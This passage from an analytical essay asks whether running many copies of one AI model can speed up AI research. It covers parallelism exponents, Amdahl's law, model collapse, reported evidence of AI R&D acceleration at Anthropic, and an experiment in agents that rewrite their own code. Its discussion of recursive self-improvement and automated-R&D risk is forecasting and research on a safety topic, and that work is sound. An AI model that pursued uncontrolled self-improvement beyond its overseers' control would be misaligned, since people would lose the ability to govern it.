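| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 16 | 100 |

Even if the correlation between copies is only 0.01, their estimates are equivalent to at most 100 independent ones, because averaging does not remove an error that all the copies share. Under the correlation formula, a company therefore eventually needs a different source of estimates. The power law has no such limit, so a company can compensate for narrowness with enough extra copies.

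Both formulas leave a lot out. A low λ can come from poor coordination or slow experiments as well as from duplicated ideas. The correlation formula describes judging ideas better than it describes finding them, since a search with a reliable checker needs only one copy to succeed. Neither formula accounts for each copy working faster. An agent that thinks ten times as fast on faster chips can do ten times as much sequential work without duplicating another copy's work, although it may still have to wait for experiments. A better model could also have better ideas as well as more of them.

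Trammell writes that the similarity between copies of a model is currently a severe limitation. He argues that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, so copies of Claude Fable 5 could be limited in the same way even if each were as clever as Einstein. But he expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to change than brains.

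### How forecasters set the exponent and treat taste

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by about three to five years compared with its previous model, largely because it expected smaller speedups from AI before that point. The newer model's default λ for coding labour is about 0.5. The model then combines this labour with computing power for experiments, and extra labour helps less if computing power does not grow too.

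The model treats research taste as a separate multiplier, set at 1 for a median researcher and 3.7 for one at the 99.9th percentile. Leaving computing power aside, matching that 3.7-fold gain by adding copies takes about 14 times as many copies if λ is 0.5, but about 690 times as many if λ is 0.2. Good judgement therefore matters more, relative to the number of copies, when the copies' output is narrower.

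The model averages taste over all researchers, so a team whose members share one view scores the same as a team with different views but the same average taste. It also applies the same parallel penalty to AIs as to people. The model has no separate setting for narrow output, though a user could lower λ to represent it.

Trammell objects to any constant λ above zero because it implies that a large enough team could make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to try changes, test them and build on the results. He therefore adds a limit set by "parallelization technology", the tools that divide research into useful tasks, coordinate them and combine the results. Methods that lead agents to propose different plans would count as part of this technology.

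If these tools improve as fast as research effort grows, the usual forecast of rapid self-improvement holds. If they improve more slowly, progress may still explode, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automation raises the growth rate once, after which it stays roughly constant.

### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay for Interconnects (2026), Lambert expects AI to do more and more of AI development without causing a sudden takeoff. He predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Some of that friction arises because similar agents are "sampling from the same distribution of solutions", so adding more of them mostly produces repetition. People also have to direct the agents, and while a researcher can find useful work for three or four, few could think of 300 tasks a day.

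He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law from computer design. If a share f of the work can run in parallel on N workers, the speedup is

1 / [(1 − f) + f/N]

If 95% of a project can run in parallel, 100 agents finish it about 17 times as fast as one agent, and 10,000 agents about 20 times as fast. The remaining 5% limits the speedup. That limit would apply even if all 10,000 agents had completely different ideas, so Amdahl's law supports Lambert's point about supervision but not his point about similarity.

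Lambert also argues that agents can automate too narrow a range of research. They can lower a single test score, while the best researchers improve many qualities at once without damaging others. *Beneath the Diff* supports this, as it found that gains carried over poorly. Lambert expects agents to take over engineering and small experiments but doubts that they will produce the next major change in method, such as models that keep learning while in use.

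Genewein and colleagues note that over the past decade, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year, and that most of the gain came from many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. An agent that only makes familiar improvements could therefore still progress quickly for some time, if enough of those improvements remain.

### Self-training without outside evidence

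Some sceptics argue that a model learning from its own output must lose variety. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, prove a version of this for simple models of training. Training a successor only to predict samples from its predecessor minimises a forward KL divergence, as other likelihood training does. This divergence is zero when the two models match, so with unlimited samples the best possible successor is an exact copy, which is no improvement.

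With a limited number of samples, the successor also loses variety. Let V be the chance that two random answers differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the last one, then on average

V next = (1 − 1/N) × V now

With 1,000 samples per generation, V falls to about 37% of its starting value after 1,000 generations. With a million samples, it falls by only 0.001% in ten generations. But V mostly reflects common answers, and rare ones can disappear much sooner. An answer with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a million samples. If it is absent, a successor that copies the frequencies in those samples will never give it. This loss is a form of model collapse, and it can happen without any preference for typical answers.

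Outside data can prevent the loss even if its share shrinks towards zero, as long as the sum of the shares over all generations grows without limit. Zenil and colleagues mix a share α of a fixed outside distribution into each generation, which multiplies the remaining gap from that distribution by 1 − α. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap falls to a tenth of its original size after nine generations and continues to approach zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size. When samples are limited, each correction must also be large compared with the sampling noise.

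Most AI research falls outside this theorem because it does not train models only to imitate themselves. Experiments show whether a new training method lowers error, timing a program shows whether it runs faster, and a proof checker rejects invalid steps. These checks can correct a model even if it wrote every proposal itself. Zenil and colleagues make the same point about self-play in chess, where a system can produce all its own games but not the rules that decide who wins.

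An outside signal prevents pure self-imitation, but it does not guarantee variety. RLVR can narrow a model even though a program checks its answers, and a test score can keep rewarding one kind of change. A system also needs to propose different things to test.

Better checkers also do not help a system choose what to measure. Chen and colleagues surveyed self-improving systems and found that nearly all of them improve against a fixed standard set by people. There is little evidence so far about systems that also rewrite the standard.

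### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic's essay gives several signs of faster research. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI.

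Experiments with fixed goals give clearer evidence of ability. Anthropic repeatedly asked its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

In another project, agents looked for better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

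Anthropic argues that progress will keep accelerating even if its models never develop good research taste, because people can concentrate on the small share of work that involves choosing directions. Amdahl's law limits this speedup. If choosing directions takes 5% of research time and AI reduces the rest to almost nothing, research becomes about 20 times as fast. Further speedups would then require people to choose directions faster, choose better ones, or let AI make some of the choices.

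The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was,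 or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than others.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but it calls the 80% figure tentative. Outsiders cannot fully check the figure because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

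Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. He says a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that agents will do as well when they choose their own directions. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

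This is strong evidence that narrow models can speed up research at least somewhat. It is much weaker evidence about open-ended discovery, because it comes from well-specified tasks, where narrowness does the least harm. A single estimate of the overall pace is also not enough to determine λ, since the pace could have doubled because each agent became better, more agents ran, or staff used them more skilfully.

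### An agent that rewrites its own code

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested part of the loop directly in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. In their system, AIDE², an inner agent tries to improve programs for machine learning and other tasks. An outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code, including how it searches and what it remembers, and keeps a rewrite if the new version scores better on hidden data. The language models stayed the same and every version had the same budget for each task, so the gains could not have come from a better model or more computing power.

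The researchers required the loop to produce several improvements, since a single improvement could be luck. Over eight days, it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites.

They also tested whether the gains transferred to four benchmarks not used to choose the rewrites, covering programming contests, machine learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered agent on all four, but an earlier version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of them.

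In the weather task, the improved agents found the same family of changes in every run, with almost identical gains. The starting agent and the human-engineered agent varied widely between runs, and each reached a comparable solution at most once. The improved agents varied less because they reliably found a good solution, so a company would have little need to run many copies of them on this task.

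The experiment does not show that self-improvement speeds up further self-improvement. In the main run, the human-engineered agent wrote all the rewrites, so no improved agent wrote its own successor. When the researchers let an improved agent do the rewriting, it also produced accepted changes, but the results were too noisy to show whether it did this better than the human-engineered agent. Testing the full loop would require several rounds in which each new agent writes the next rewrite, with enough repeated runs to measure whether later rounds bring larger gains.

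### Prevention, delay or a ceiling

Narrow output could prevent self-improvement from accelerating, slow the acceleration, or allow it until agents reach a limit they can't pass without a new approach. A forecast would be quite different in each case.

If narrow output prevented acceleration, extra agents would add almost nothing and AI would not speed up research. METR's estimate makes this unlikely for well-specified work. Narrow output could still limit acceleration, because people chose the goals in these projects and so supplied some of the variety, as they did in the *Atria Dawn* project. The speedup could fade if companies stopped having people choose the goals.

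If narrowness only slows acceleration, more copies keep helping, but a given gain takes longer. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If the number of copies grows at the same rate, their combined contribution becomes ten times as large in two years when λ is 0.5, but in five years when λ is 0.2. Forecasts would need later dates, and the loop might slow down rather than accelerate if λ fell below β.

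A ceiling would be hard to see in advance. Progress could be fast until agents had exhausted the approaches they could find, then level off no matter how many copies were running. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, progress stalls until someone finds a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind all current leading models. The company considers this unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off yet. That shows only that any ceiling is above current abilities, and agents could become far more capable before reaching it.

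| Effect of narrowness | Ten times as many copies of one model | Adding different models or people's ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents acceleration | Hardly any extra progress at any team size | A large gain from the start |
| Slows acceleration | A similar, modest gain at each tenfold increase | A larger gain at each tenfold increase |
| Sets a ceiling | Good gains at first, then almost none | A jump after the copies have stalled |

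Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. But later improvements are harder to find, so a large group can look inefficient simply because it has made more progress. Researchers could avoid this by comparing how long different groups take to reach the same result. If 100 agents need one day and ten agents need about 3.2 days, λ is 0.5. If ten agents need only 1.6 days, λ is 0.2.

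Researchers could estimate how much of the loss comes from narrow ideas by comparing copies of one model with equally capable teams of different models, using the same tools and computing power. If the mixed teams had a higher λ, the difference would be a minimum estimate of the loss from narrow ideas, since different models also miss some of the same ideas.

Companies could add evidence from real projects by recording whether a person or an AI agent first proposed each change that improved a model. If the agents were free to propose their own directions and their number grew tenfold, but nearly all the large gains still came from people's ideas, a ceiling would become more likely. Outside evaluators would need permission to publish at least the totals, and companies may refuse for the same competitive reasons Anthropic gave for its redactions.
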